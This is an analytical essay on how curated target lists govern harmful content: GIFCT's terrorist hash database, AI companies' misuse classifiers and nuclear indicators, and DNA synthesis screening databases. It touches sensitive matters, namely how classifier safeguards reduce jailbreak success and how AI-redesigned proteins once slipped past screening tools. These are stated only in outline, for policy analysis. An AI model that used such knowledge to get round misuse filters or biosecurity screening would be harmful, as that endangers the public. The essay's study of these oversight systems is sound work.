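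GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) sets out the resulting criteria. Material qualifies if a UN-listed terrorist entity produced it, or if a perpetrator or accomplice made it in connection with an attack that triggered the incident procedure. Otherwise it has to pass four behavioural tests:

- its producer is not a government body, such as a national army
- it carries a visible mark of a violent movement or ideology, such as a logo or slogan
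- the movement's core ideology advocates hatred of people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sex
- the material itself calls for violence in support of that ideology.

The material must also be an attacker's manifesto, a branded publication or a link received through Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative launched by the UN's counter-terrorism directorate. GIFCT worked with outside experts to pick the first manifestos and publications.

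These tests are narrower than many companies' own rules. They exclude an army's propaganda, however brutal, and an angry post that never calls for violence. The second and third tests still require judgement about whether a symbol marks a violent movement and whether hatred is central to its beliefs.

GIFCT's descriptions of its criteria also differ on which UN sanctions list they refer to. The 2022 document refers to the Consolidated List, which combines all the Security Council's sanctions lists. The annual report for 2025 refers to the narrower list under Resolution 1267, which covers al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. The Taliban are on the Consolidated List but not the 1267 list, so a reader of both documents can't be sure whether a new Taliban video qualifies.

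The labels give a rough idea of what members add. About 92 per cent of hashes carried a behavioural label at the end of 2025, and about three-quarters of those labels were for "glorification of terrorist acts", which GIFCT defines as content that glorifies, praises, condones or celebrates attacks after they have happened. Imminent threats made up 2 per cent and recruitment or instruction 6 per cent. Most of the database therefore concerns propaganda about past attacks, which is harder to distinguish from legitimate speech than a bomb-making manual is.

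### Who decides, and how large the database is

A small staff under an executive director runs GIFCT day to day. Its Operating Board provides the budget and consists entirely of companies: Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, which helped found the forum, and up to two others that the members elect each year. The members elected Discord and Twitch for 2026. An Independent Advisory Committee of 18 experts from civil society and government advises the forum. Civil society has a majority on the committee, but Allison-Hope and colleagues noted that only the companies had the power to make decisions.

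The moderators who add hashes work for the member companies, so those companies make most decisions about individual entries. Meta managed the database until 2022, when GIFCT took over. GIFCT's staff can now also create hashes.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | 370,000 | 408,000 | 408,000 |
| Members | 22 | 33 | 39 |
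| Hashes with feedback from another member | 1.6% | About 2% | About 2% |

A "distinct item" is a cluster of files that look the same or nearly the same to a person. Each item has about six hashes on average, because people crop, compress and re-edit videos before reposting them. The video of a killing in Udaipur, India, in June 2022 accounts for 119,764 hashes, or about 5 per cent of the database, while the recording of an attack on a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, accounts for three.

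Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items stayed at about 408,000, so most of the new hashes were probably other versions of material already in the database. GIFCT gives 123,500 as both the number of hashes members added and the database's growth over the year. Both figures can be right only if members removed hardly any hashes.

Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox, Snap and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. X, formerly Twitter and one of the four founders, left to focus on what GIFCT called its internal trust and safety efforts. Its departure shows a weakness in a rule that lets only the contributor remove a hash, because someone else has to take responsibility for a contributor's old entries when it leaves.

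A company can belong to GIFCT without using the database. GIFCT lists 23 companies and platforms that have connected to it or are connecting, and none of the seven new members is among them.

GIFCT spent about $3.2 million in 2025, including about $216,000 on the database and incident response combined. Members pay their own moderators, so the full cost of the system is much higher. But $216,000 is a small sum to cover any central checking of 2.4 million hashes.

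### Public criteria, unreadable entries

Anyone can read the criteria, but outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the video behind it meets them. Someone with a copy of the video could compute its hash, but only GIFCT and participating members can search the database for a match. Even with access, outsiders could check only files they already had.

GIFCT's staff face much the same difficulty. The forum does not store the original files, so in 2022 it had to ask several members to check random samples of the hashes they had contributed. The members reported no significant quality problems. They found and corrected a very small number of wrong labels and even fewer files that did not belong in the database. Those files were all connected to terrorist or violent extremist material, and GIFCT described them as finely balanced judgements. This is mildly reassuring, but the members were checking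 their own contributions, and GIFCT published neither a sample size nor an error rate.

By late 2022 a second company had given an opinion on 34,014 hashes, and about 6 per cent of those opinions were that the file did not meet the criteria. GIFCT also expressed these roughly 2,000 disputed hashes as 0.097 per cent of the database. That 0.097 per cent is not an error rate, because no second company had commented on about 98 per cent of the hashes. The 6 per cent figure can't be applied to the whole database either, because members do not choose at random which hashes to comment on, and GIFCT warned against extrapolating from it.

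For some entries, nobody can now find out what the file contained. Companies delete material after a while to comply with privacy law, and Allison-Hope and colleagues put the usual limit under the US Stored Communications Act at 90 days. GIFCT's general policy in 2022 was to keep the hash anyway, so members could still recognise the file if someone uploaded it again. That makes sense for a known execution video, but if the original moderator made a mistake, the entry stays in the database after the file that would reveal the mistake has been deleted.

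Almost everyone Allison-Hope and colleagues consulted agreed that an outside body should review the database, but they did not agree on how. Contributors could each keep a store of the original files for reviewers to inspect, or GIFCT could keep a central one. Laws against holding terrorist material are an obstacle to both plans, and some of those consulted feared that a central store would attract attackers. A reviewer could instead compare the hashes with Tech Against Terrorism's collection of known terrorist content. The assessment rated this the most feasible short-term option, but it would mainly confirm correct entries, because a wrongly listed news report would fail to match anything in the collection, as would a genuine propaganda video that the collection lacked.

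Cryptographic proofs could establish that nobody had secretly altered the list, but not that a video had met the criteria. To check that, people with suitable access would still have to watch some of the material. In a separate assessment of Lantern, a programme through which companies share warning signs of child abuse, BSR suggested giving some information to the public and more to a selected group. That approach would suit GIFCT, because a reviewer could see the files without the forum having to publish them.

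### The bias toward Islamist content and what GIFCT changed

Allison-Hope and colleagues spoke to about 40 people and organisations outside the member companies between December 2020 and May 2021. GIFCT paid for the work, though BSR kept editorial control. The assessment describes a disproportionate focus on Islamist extremism across counterterrorism, and attributes it to the lack of an agreed definition of terrorism and the politics around the subject. A database built on the UN list had inherited that bias. Muslims were more likely to have legitimate posts removed, while white supremacists, who often belong to no formal group, were more likely to go undetected.

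The only published breakdown by ideology supports the same conclusion, but it is weak evidence. In 2022, 96.56 per cent of the hashes with an ideology label were labelled "Islamist extremism". However, the labels were new and optional, and only about 1,000 of the 2.1 million hashes (0.05 per cent) had one. The original criteria are better evidence, because for the first two years they admitted little other than Islamist extremist content.

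GIFCT accepted the criticism, and the behavioural tests were partly a response to it. The incident procedure has also changed the mix of content in the database. Hashes of the videos that far-right attackers made in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo now number about 169,000, or 7 per cent of the database. Hundreds of thousands of older hashes from UN-listed groups remain, so the balance can only shift slowly unless members remove some of them.

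The assessment made 47 recommendations. GIFCT adopted a human rights policy, published more figures and took over management of the database from Meta. It also credits the assessment for the two elected seats on its board. Allison-Hope and colleagues had asked it to consider going further and letting people from outside the industry sit on the board and share in its decisions. Discord and Twitch broaden the range of companies represented, but neither comes from outside the industry.

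They had also wanted every contributor to have a person, and ideally two, approve each hash before adding it. If a government suggested an entry, they wanted the label to name that government, which would let other members discount the hash if they distrusted that government. They also wanted GIFCT to publish how many government suggestions it had received and accepted.

In 2024 GIFCT convened a working group on the database, led by researchers from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. According to GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* (2024), the group aimed to make the database more transparent and accurate. It included member companies and experts from six government and civil-society organisations, and START wrote a report with recommendations. In February 2025, GIFCT (2025) undertook to implement recommendations throughout the year. Among other things, the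 group found barriers that discouraged members from commenting on one another's hashes. In its next annual report, GIFCT (2025) promised to address these barriers and refine the criteria.

The visible results a year later were modest. The share of hashes with feedback was still about 2 per cent, and the annual report for 2025 linked to the same criteria document from December 2022. GIFCT began publishing the number of hashes for each attack instead of percentages. It also planned a new group for 2026 to look for further improvements, including ways to analyse audio and share links. Some of the advice in START's transparency review may have led to changes inside the database that outsiders can't see.

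In May 2026, GIFCT's *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* described a continuing process of assessing risks, acting on them, tracking the effects and reporting the findings. The process covers the database and the forum's other tools, and is close to what the 2021 assessment recommended. Its value will depend on whether the reports include errors and removals, which the annual figures have so far covered in little detail.

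### Content cartels and censorship creep

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies online speech, gave the best-known criticism of arrangements like GIFCT's. Many people worry that one company can decide what much of the world may say online, and competition between platforms is one answer. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) pointed out that cooperation can undo the benefit of competition, because users gain nothing by moving to a rival platform if it consults the same list and removes the same material. She warned that an unaccountable cartel could be as harmful as an unaccountable monopoly.

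Part of Douek's essay explores what could make companies' cooperation legitimate, and she did not want them to stop cooperating. In slides for a talk at the US National Academies, she objected that outsiders do not know what is in GIFCT's database and that the definition of glorification is unclear, although that label then covered 72 per cent of the database. She also objected that people have no remedy for mistakes, and that removals under a company's terms of service apply worldwide without any court's involvement. She asked for transparency, independent oversight, a way to correct errors and limits on expansion.

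Danielle Citron, a law professor, raised the problem of expansion before the database was fully running. In *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018), she argued that the companies had adopted stricter speech rules largely under pressure from governments. The timing supports her argument, since they announced the database on 5 December 2016, a day before the European Commission published a report sharply criticising their record on removing hate speech. In a shorter paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, she warned that vague terms such as "violent extremist material" could come to cover political dissent and cultural commentary. A government that could not lawfully ban a speech might still persuade companies to treat it as extremist, and the shared database would then spread that decision to other platforms.

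GIFCT replies that its members keep their own rules, which is a good answer to the claim that one company's decision automatically becomes everyone's. BSR's interviews partly support this answer. People familiar with small platforms told BSR that these platforms often review matches by hand because they can't afford automated moderation.

Other evidence suggests that this answer is incomplete. In the same interviews, large companies described the database as a source of tips, while small ones said it greatly increased the amount they removed. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), an account of a discussion about such databases, warns that smaller platforms have less capacity to review matches. Moderators are also probably influenced by seeing that another company has already labelled a clip as terrorist propaganda.

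The members' own rules do not solve the transparency problem either. Meta, for example, applies an unpublished list of dangerous organisations. A user who loses a post after a match may therefore be unable to read either the entry in GIFCT's database or the platform's list.

GIFCT has expanded its criteria since Citron wrote, but none of them covers ordinary dissent. On the available evidence, the creep she feared has not happened in the written rules, though the public can't judge whether it has happened in the database entries. Companies are also sharing more kinds of data. Global Network Initiative describes a rapid move from hashes of files to "signals" such as web addresses and usernames. These signals carry a higher risk of misidentification, and a username points to a person rather than just a file.

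Despite these risks, the database has clear benefits. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* credits GIFCT's incident procedures with helping to limit the spread of attackers' live streams and manifestos, and calls them a marked improvement on the late 2010s. One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought that abandoning shared hashes would probably harm human rights more than using them. Most of Douek's demands are compatible with that view, because independent checks and a right of correction would not require shutting the database down.

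### AI misuse filters: a list made of rules

AI companies use classifiers, which are models that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to belong to a forbidden category. A database of forbidden questions would be of little use because a person who wants a chatbot's help with a nerve agent can phrase the request in many ways. The criteria are the written descriptions of the forbidden categories, and the matching rule is the score at which the system intervenes. There are few entries in the ordinary sense, apart from the examples on which a company trains the classifier.

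The companies choose the categories themselves. Their usage policies prohibit a wide range of conduct, from fraud to harassment, but the companies reserve their strongest filters for a few dangers named in separate safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists three categories to track closely: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A category qualifies if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

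The main laboratories classify risks differently. OpenAI's 2025 framework puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a second tier for further research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups them with chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in September 2025, does the same and also has a category for harmful manipulation. These differences are public, so critics can dispute them. They also mean that one company may apply a specialised filter to a question that another leaves to its model's general training.

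Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) explains in some detail how the company turns written rules into a filter. The rules are in a "constitution", a plain-language document that lists classes of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic gives the example of allowing a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers, both permitted and forbidden, then translates and rephrases them. The researchers train one classifier on these samples to check what users ask and another to check the model's answer as it appears, so the system can stop an answer halfway. When the company changes a rule, it generates new samples and retrains the classifiers.

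The permitted classes matter as much as the forbidden ones, because without examples of ordinary chemistry, a classifier might learn to block any mention of a toxic compound. In the researchers' tests, the share of artificial attacks that succeeded fell from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 38 in every 10,000. If only one request in 100,000 came from someone dangerous, nearly all the people affected would be innocent. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a later version refused about 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

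Publishing the rules does not fully reveal what the filter flags. A GIFCT member can in principle retrieve the video behind a hash and compare it with the criteria, but a classifier has no list of entries to check. It relies on millions of numerical settings that nobody can read as a rule, so even the company that wrote the constitution can find out what the classifier flags only by testing it. An outside reviewer would therefore need access to the working classifier and a good set of difficult but legitimate questions.

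#### Nuclear indicators from the government

Anthropic lacked some of the knowledge it needed to write the rules on nuclear weapons, because much of what makes a question alarming is classified. It also did not want to hand its users' conversations to officials. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, which Anthropic published in August 2025, describes how the company worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to get around both problems.

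NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, so NNSA did not need to see real ones. The classifier sorted 96 per cent of the conversations correctly in these early tests, missing about 5 per cent of the dangerous requests and raising no false alarms.

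After Anthropic began running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic, it flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons, which were in the news because of events in the Middle East. A second check, which examined flagged conversations in groups, identified these as discussion of current events. The perfect score on false alarms in testing therefore calls for caution, because artificial test questions can't anticipate what people will later want to discuss.

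This arrangement gives a government more influence over the target list than GIFCT allows. Officials supplied the indicators, and the public can't read them. The case for both is strong here, because few people outside government know which technical details matter and a published list might reveal them. The subject is also narrow. Secret government indicators of "extremism" would deserve more suspicion, because officials have no comparable technical expertise in that area and have a political interest in what counts as extremism.

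#### Exemptions for legitimate work

A vaccine researcher may need to ask questions that resemble those of someone making a weapon. Companies can narrow what their filters flag. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed them at extended help with the whole process of making a weapon, beyond what people could already do without a language model. Filters will still flag some legitimate work, so companies have also begun to exempt users they have vetted.

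OpenAI's August 2025 account of GPT-5's safety measures describes a special access programme for the life sciences. OpenAI selects institutions based on their purpose and their biosafety and security controls, and lets them use a less restricted model for work such as biodefence. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security specialists who verify their identity use its models for defensive work that the ordinary filters might block. Anthropic's policy also calls for criteria for when trusted users may have a model with reduced safeguards.

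Such a programme creates another list, of people whom the filter should treat differently. It lets the company keep a cautious rule for the public without blocking all the research that the rule would catch. It also makes the company the judge of who counts as a legitimate scientist. A large university can produce a biosafety committee's approval and a security plan within days, while a small start-up or a hospital laboratory in a poor country may have equally good reasons for its questions but much less paperwork to prove it.

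## Lists of dangerous DNA sequences and chemicals, and the hazard of publishing them

Governments publish lists of dangerous microbes and toxins, but a DNA synthesis company can't reliably identify dangerous orders just by matching them against the public genomes of the listed organisms. Most of the genes in even the worst microbes are harmless, and many also occur in harmless organisms. To flag the right orders, someone has to judge sequences by what they do. Companies could screen orders better with a list of those judgements than with a list of organisms, but it would also be more useful to someone planning a weapon.

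### One dangerous microbe, thousands of ordinary genes

American companies work mainly from two official lists. The Select Agents and Toxins list covers microbes and toxins that laboratories may hold only with the government's approval, and the Commerce Control List covers those that need an export licence. Many other countries follow the common lists of the Australia Group, an informal body of governments that coordinates export controls. Diggans and Leproust (2019), in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, describe such lists as proxies. A company wants to know whether somebody could use the ordered sequence to cause serious harm, and the name of the organism it came from is only a rough guide to that.

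A few of the anthrax bacterium's more than 5,000 genes encode its toxin. Others encode ribosomal RNA, which every cell uses to make proteins, and harmless soil bacteria carry nearly identical copies. Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, point out that most genes in the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague have little or nothing to do with what makes them dangerous. A company that flagged every gene in these bacteria would spend much of its time investigating ordinary research.

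A gene that contributes to disease in one microbe may be harmless in another. Nearly 70 per cent of the virulence factors (molecules that help a microbe cause disease) in disease-causing bacteria also occur in organisms that cause no disease, according to *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023). A protein that helps bacteria cling to a surface, for instance, might help one species infect a lung and another live on a leaf.

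The organism's name is a better guide to whether a sequence is dangerous for viruses, which have few genes and need most of them. For some toxins, such as ricin, a single protein is enough to cause harm. Diggans and Leproust contrast ricin with tularaemia, a bacterial disease that may depend on hundreds of genes working together. None of those genes makes the bacterium dangerous by itself, so a list of organisms flags too many sequences, and a list of individual genes can miss the combination that causes disease.

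Under screening guidance that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in October 2023, a sequence is of concern if its closest known match belongs to a listed microbe or toxin, unless the same sequence also occurs in an unlisted one. Because of this exception, companies don't have to flag ribosomal RNA and many other sequences that all bacteria share. HHS also recommended that, as soon as practical, companies flag any sequence "known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity", whatever organism it comes from.

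### Listing genes by what they do

That recommendation points towards a different kind of target list, with entries for harmful functions instead of organisms.

| | List by organism | List by function |
|---|---|---|
| Typical entry | A microbe or toxin | A sequence with a harmful role |
| Evidence for adding it | The organism or toxin has caused serious harm, or could | Experiments show what the sequence does |
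| Common error | Flagging a listed microbe's harmless genes | Relying on a wrong label |
| What publication reveals | Little that a textbook does not | Which genes experts think matter |

Wrong labels are common because of how biologists look for virulence factors. A researcher deletes a gene from a microbe and checks whether the microbe can still infect an animal. If it can't, the gene looks like a virulence factor, but the microbe may simply have needed the gene to stay alive. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern* describes how researchers labeled genes for metabolism and cell structure as virulence factors in this way. A company that copied every such label into its database would again flag ordinary genes.

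Godbold, Ternus and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Limiting 'Sequences of Concern'*, want screeners to treat genes of unknown function as harmless, except in viruses. Under their rule, a non-viral sequence is of concern only if published research has demonstrated a harmful function in the sequence it most resembles. Alexanian and colleagues add, as a practical reason, that a gene too obscure for experts to assess is probably also too obscure for anyone to misuse easily.

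That reasoning depends on how much people know, which changes over time. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, Able, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) expect that as models improve, screening will rely more on software that predicts what a sequence does. They say the field still needs standard definitions of harmful functions, ways to evaluate the software, and more experiments on hazardous functions. Experiments that show which genes are hazardous produce knowledge that some biosecurity experts would prefer not to spread. Predictive software would make the target list more like an AI company's misuse filter, which reviewers can check only by testing it.

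In the meantime, companies have to interpret the official definitions. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) compares several of them and finds vague phrases about what "contributes" to disease, which companies are often left to interpret themselves. A cautious company may lose customers to less cautious competitors, who risk a penalty if officials later disagree with their interpretation.

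### Where existing tools agree

Alexanian and colleagues measured how much this vagueness matters in practice. They assembled about 1.1 million sequences from listed microbes and toxins, their unlisted relatives, common laboratory organisms and standard engineered parts. They ran every sequence through four screening systems that different organisations had developed independently, and sorted the results by a simple rule:

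- "Flag" if at least one system flagged the sequence and none cleared it
- "No Flag" if at least two systems cleared it and none flagged it
- "Disputed" if at least one system flagged it and at least one cleared it
- "Optional Flag" for the rest, mostly genes that nobody understands well.

The rule is cautious because one system is enough to flag a sequence when the others return no verdict, while clearing a sequence takes two systems.

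The systems agreed on 80.5 per cent of the sequences. Agreement was lower, at 52.8 per cent, for sequences from the listed microbes and toxins, mainly because many of their genes are poorly understood. The systems outright disagreed on 4.4 per cent of all sequences, about 48,000. Disputes about bacteria were mostly over what a gene does, and those about viruses were mostly over how closely one virus is related to another. Certain classes of toxin caused the most disagreement, because the systems' developers define risk differently.

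These figures are encouraging, but the four systems could agree and still be wrong if their developers learned from the same papers and databases. Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that the systems have no special authority. The figures also come from a test collection in which listed organisms and their relatives are far more common than in real orders.

### Who decides

In the United States, HHS and the Department of Agriculture must review the Select Agents and Toxins list at least every two years. In rules that took effect in January 2025, they removed several agents, including three species of the bacterium *Brucella*. They publish proposed changes, invite comments and explain their final decisions, so a scientist who thinks a microbe does not belong on the list can read the entry, object and see the reply. A person on the terrorist watchlist cannot count on being able to do any of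 these things. The Australia Group's members change their common lists by consensus, and each government then applies the changes through its own law.

Companies turn the names on these lists into sequences. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, curates a Regulated Pathogen Database. Hoffmann, Diggans and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safety by design* that it combines data on all the organisms on the American list, the Australia Group's lists and other national lists. Members translate each order into the proteins it could encode, so they can compare likely functions as well as DNA.

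Non-profit organisations offer two further options. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, maintains the Common Mechanism, a free screening tool with its own database, and SecureDNA's curators maintain another database. No government appointed the people who decide which sequences these tools flag, and a company that adopts either tool largely adopts their judgement.

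For a long time no government offered an alternative. In 2006 an official American advisory board asked the government to clarify which genes its export controls covered. Almost two decades later, Beal and Alexanian wrote in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025) that they knew of no effort to build a government database of such sequences in the US, the UK or the EU. France came closest in 2023, when it began to require licences for specific bacterial genes.

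Beal and Alexanian lead the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which attempts to fill this gap. Its members include synthesis companies, the major developers of screening tools, policymakers and scientists. Any member can point out a problem with the definition of a sequence of concern and draft a change, which must cite scientific literature. Members discuss the draft until no serious technical objection remains. The moderators then give a week's notice and hold a week-long poll to confirm the agreement.

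In the 11 months before the first release in September 2025, members put forward 23 proposals. They adopted 18 unanimously and four with one vote against each, and the member who proposed the remaining one withdrew it. The new rules cut the number of disputed sequences from listed viruses by 44.3 per cent, but reduced the number across the whole collection by only 10.7 per cent, because members had concentrated on viruses that could cause a human pandemic. Bacteria and fungi were among their priorities for 2026.

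Beal and Alexanian argue that industry should lead this work because security officials find it easier to call a sequence dangerous than to declare it safe. Officials who add names to the terrorist watchlist face a similar incentive. But a company saves money whenever the consortium clears a harmless gene, so it has a reason to propose clearances and produce supporting evidence.

The same incentive could lead companies to clear too much. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own rules, among the main risks for screening policy. The near-unanimous votes could reflect careful preparation, as the consortium believes, or members who already think alike. Beal and Alexanian answer that security officials would still review the standard, and that governments must be satisfied with its coverage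 before they enforce it. Their case is strongest for clearing obviously harmless genes, where the evidence is public and a mistake is unlikely, and weaker for disputed sequences, where a company's interest may differ from the public's.

### The rules in late 2026

American screening policy developed piecemeal. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus, and describe a series of reactions by companies and the government. HHS issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and widened it in 2023. In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which companies would attest that they screened orders, and researchers with federal funding would buy from those companies. The framework would have widened the definition of a sequence of concern from organisms to functions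 on 13 October 2026.

President Trump interrupted that timetable on 5 May 2025 by signing Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to revise or replace the framework and make screening verifiable. The deadline passed that August without a new version. On ASPR's public page, *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, HHS promised an update once the revised framework was available. Companies were left with an old framework that the government had disowned and no new one. In June 2026 life scientists, technologists, national-security experts and former White House officials called on lawmakers to act in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, the biotechnology news outlet GEN reported.

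The White House released the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the policy's main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy any synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesisers from "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must check who their customers are, send orders through a verified screener, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

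The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will maintain both the target list and the algorithm for deciding what counts as a sequence of concern. This is the most important change in control of the list. Companies, consortia and non-profits had been working out the entries and the matching rule among themselves. NIST will also test screeners against its standards, whereas the 2024 framework let companies choose their own software and attest to their own compliance. NIST has already helped the industry build a small set of test sequences, so it could draw on the consortium's work instead of starting again.

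HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. If a researcher breaks the rules, the institution can lose its funding, and the penalties include up to five years without federal money.

Drew Endy of Stanford University called the policy's move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money for it (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, citing coverage in *Science*). The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. Funding affects the quality of the list as well as the timetable, because a database of sequences needs curators for as long as anyone uses it.

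The policy binds people through their federal grants, so it does not cover privately funded buyers. A later president could also revise it. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers by combining two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. Under NTI's proposal, the Commerce Department would issue binding rules and review them every two years.

The UK issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. It supplied no list of sequences, but invited academics, companies and think tanks to develop a database and to work out which sequences from dangerous microbes need no screening. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal requirement if the European Parliament and the member states approve it. In June 2026 Alexanian and colleagues still described both the UK and the EU as developing regulations.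 Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to follow them to sell to American customers.

### The case for a shared database

If every company needs the same judgements about the same genes, it seems wasteful for each to make them alone. *DNA Synthesis and Biosecurity* (2015), a report by Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman for the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, set out the case for a shared, curated database. Four years later, Diggans and Leproust went further, calling for a continuing effort to catalogue in detail how proteins and networks of genes can cause harm.

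Consistency is one benefit. A customer should get the same answer from every company, so that honest laboratories know what to expect and companies do not lose business by being careful.

Cost also matters. Software can compare an order with a database for almost nothing, but a trained biologist has to examine each flag, and Hoffmann and colleagues describe a high rate of false alarms. If a biologist who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour per flag, and the software flags one order in 50, review adds an average of $1 per order. That is 0.2 per cent of the price of a $500 order but 2 per cent of a $50 one. These numbers are illustrative, but screening does take up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper, even if its own cost stays the same. Better database entries would reduce the number of flags, and companies could share the cost of writing them.

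A shared database also makes errors easier to find and correct. After members of the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium agreed that ribosomal RNA is harmless, they searched the test collection, found some ribosomal RNA in the wrong category and moved it. Some tools had also treated a gene in the bacterium that causes epidemic typhus as a virulence factor while others had not, a disagreement that could have lasted indefinitely across four separate private databases. The members decided the gene was harmless, and the developers of the participating screening systems updated their software.

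### The case against

A catalogue of genes that increase harm could itself help a weapons programme. The people best able to compile one are experts in how microbes cause disease, who would read thousands of papers, discard the mistaken claims and sort the rest by the kind of harm involved. Without it, a weapons programme would have to do this work itself, probably with less skilled people.

The argument assumes that knowledge of which genes matter is a real obstacle. A well-funded state programme could hire its own experts, so a catalogue would mainly save it time. A lone amateur might lack the skill to use one. A catalogue would probably be most useful to people in between, such as a small group with some laboratory training but no specialist in disease. Nobody has measured how many such people there are or how much time a catalogue would save them, so the size of the risk is a matter of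 judgement.

Correcting errors in a shared database makes it more useful but also more hazardous to publish. Public databases contain many genes that researchers mislabelled as virulence factors, and anyone who relied on those labels would waste effort on harmless genes. Curators who remove the bad labels improve screening, but if they publish the corrected list, they also help weapon makers avoid those genes.

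The usual reply is that anyone can already download the genome of a listed microbe, so a list of its sequences reveals nothing new. The strength of this argument depends on which kind of information the database contains.

The raw sequences, meaning the strings of DNA letters, are mostly public already. Alexanian and colleagues took their test sequences from the public archive of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. A list that only pointed to those records would add very little to what the published lists of organisms already reveal. Withdrawing the records now would do little good because researchers around the world have copies.

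Much of the annotation describing what each part of a sequence does is also public, in journal articles and in open collections such as the Virulence Factor Database. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, used such sources for the Common Mechanism, including only proteins that occur in listed microbes and toxins and that existing public databases had already linked to risk. They concluded that releasing the result posed only a minimal information hazard. That seems right for a collection of existing labels, but it would not hold for a new expert ranking of them, because the ranking itself would be new information even if every fact behind it was already public.

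The reply that the sequences are already public fails for predicted variants, which are altered sequences that a computer model predicts will work as well as the original, or nearly so. These variants may not exist in any organism or archive until someone computes them. Wheeler and colleagues accordingly treat future databases with novel sequences and functional variants as a different case from their own. Better design software will let more people compute variants themselves, which may in time weaken the case for secrecy, but an expert-checked list would still be more useful than unchecked output from a model.

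Some entries can be published without risk. A ruling that ribosomal RNA is harmless does not help anyone make a weapon, and it saves companies from each paying someone to examine the same false alarm. The dispute is therefore about only part of the database. If NIST publishes its general definition and its rulings on harmless genes, companies will get much of the consistency they want, even if the remaining entries stay secret.

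### Sharing with some people and not others

An organisation can give different people access to different parts of a database instead of publishing all of it or keeping it all secret. Researchers led by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft tried this with a 2025 paper in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They found that screening software could miss some harmful proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. Developers updated the software, and later tests in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) confirmed that the updated tools were effective.

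The researchers wanted other scientists to be able to check the work, but their data included redesigned proteins of the kind that no public archive holds. They published the paper and gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, which sorts them into tiers by potential harm. Scientists who want access must give their name, institution and purpose. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement limiting their use of the material. The arrangement allows IBBIS to release material openly if it stops being hazardous, and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

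These last two provisions address common problems with secret lists. Someone has to be responsible for reviewing whether an entry still needs to be secret, or it will stay secret by default. If the custodian ceases to exist, the data should not be lost or left on computers that are sold.

The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium has adopted a simpler form of managed access. It published an account of its methods and results but licenses the test collection only to qualified organisations, partly because of the information hazard and partly because it plans to support itself with user fees.

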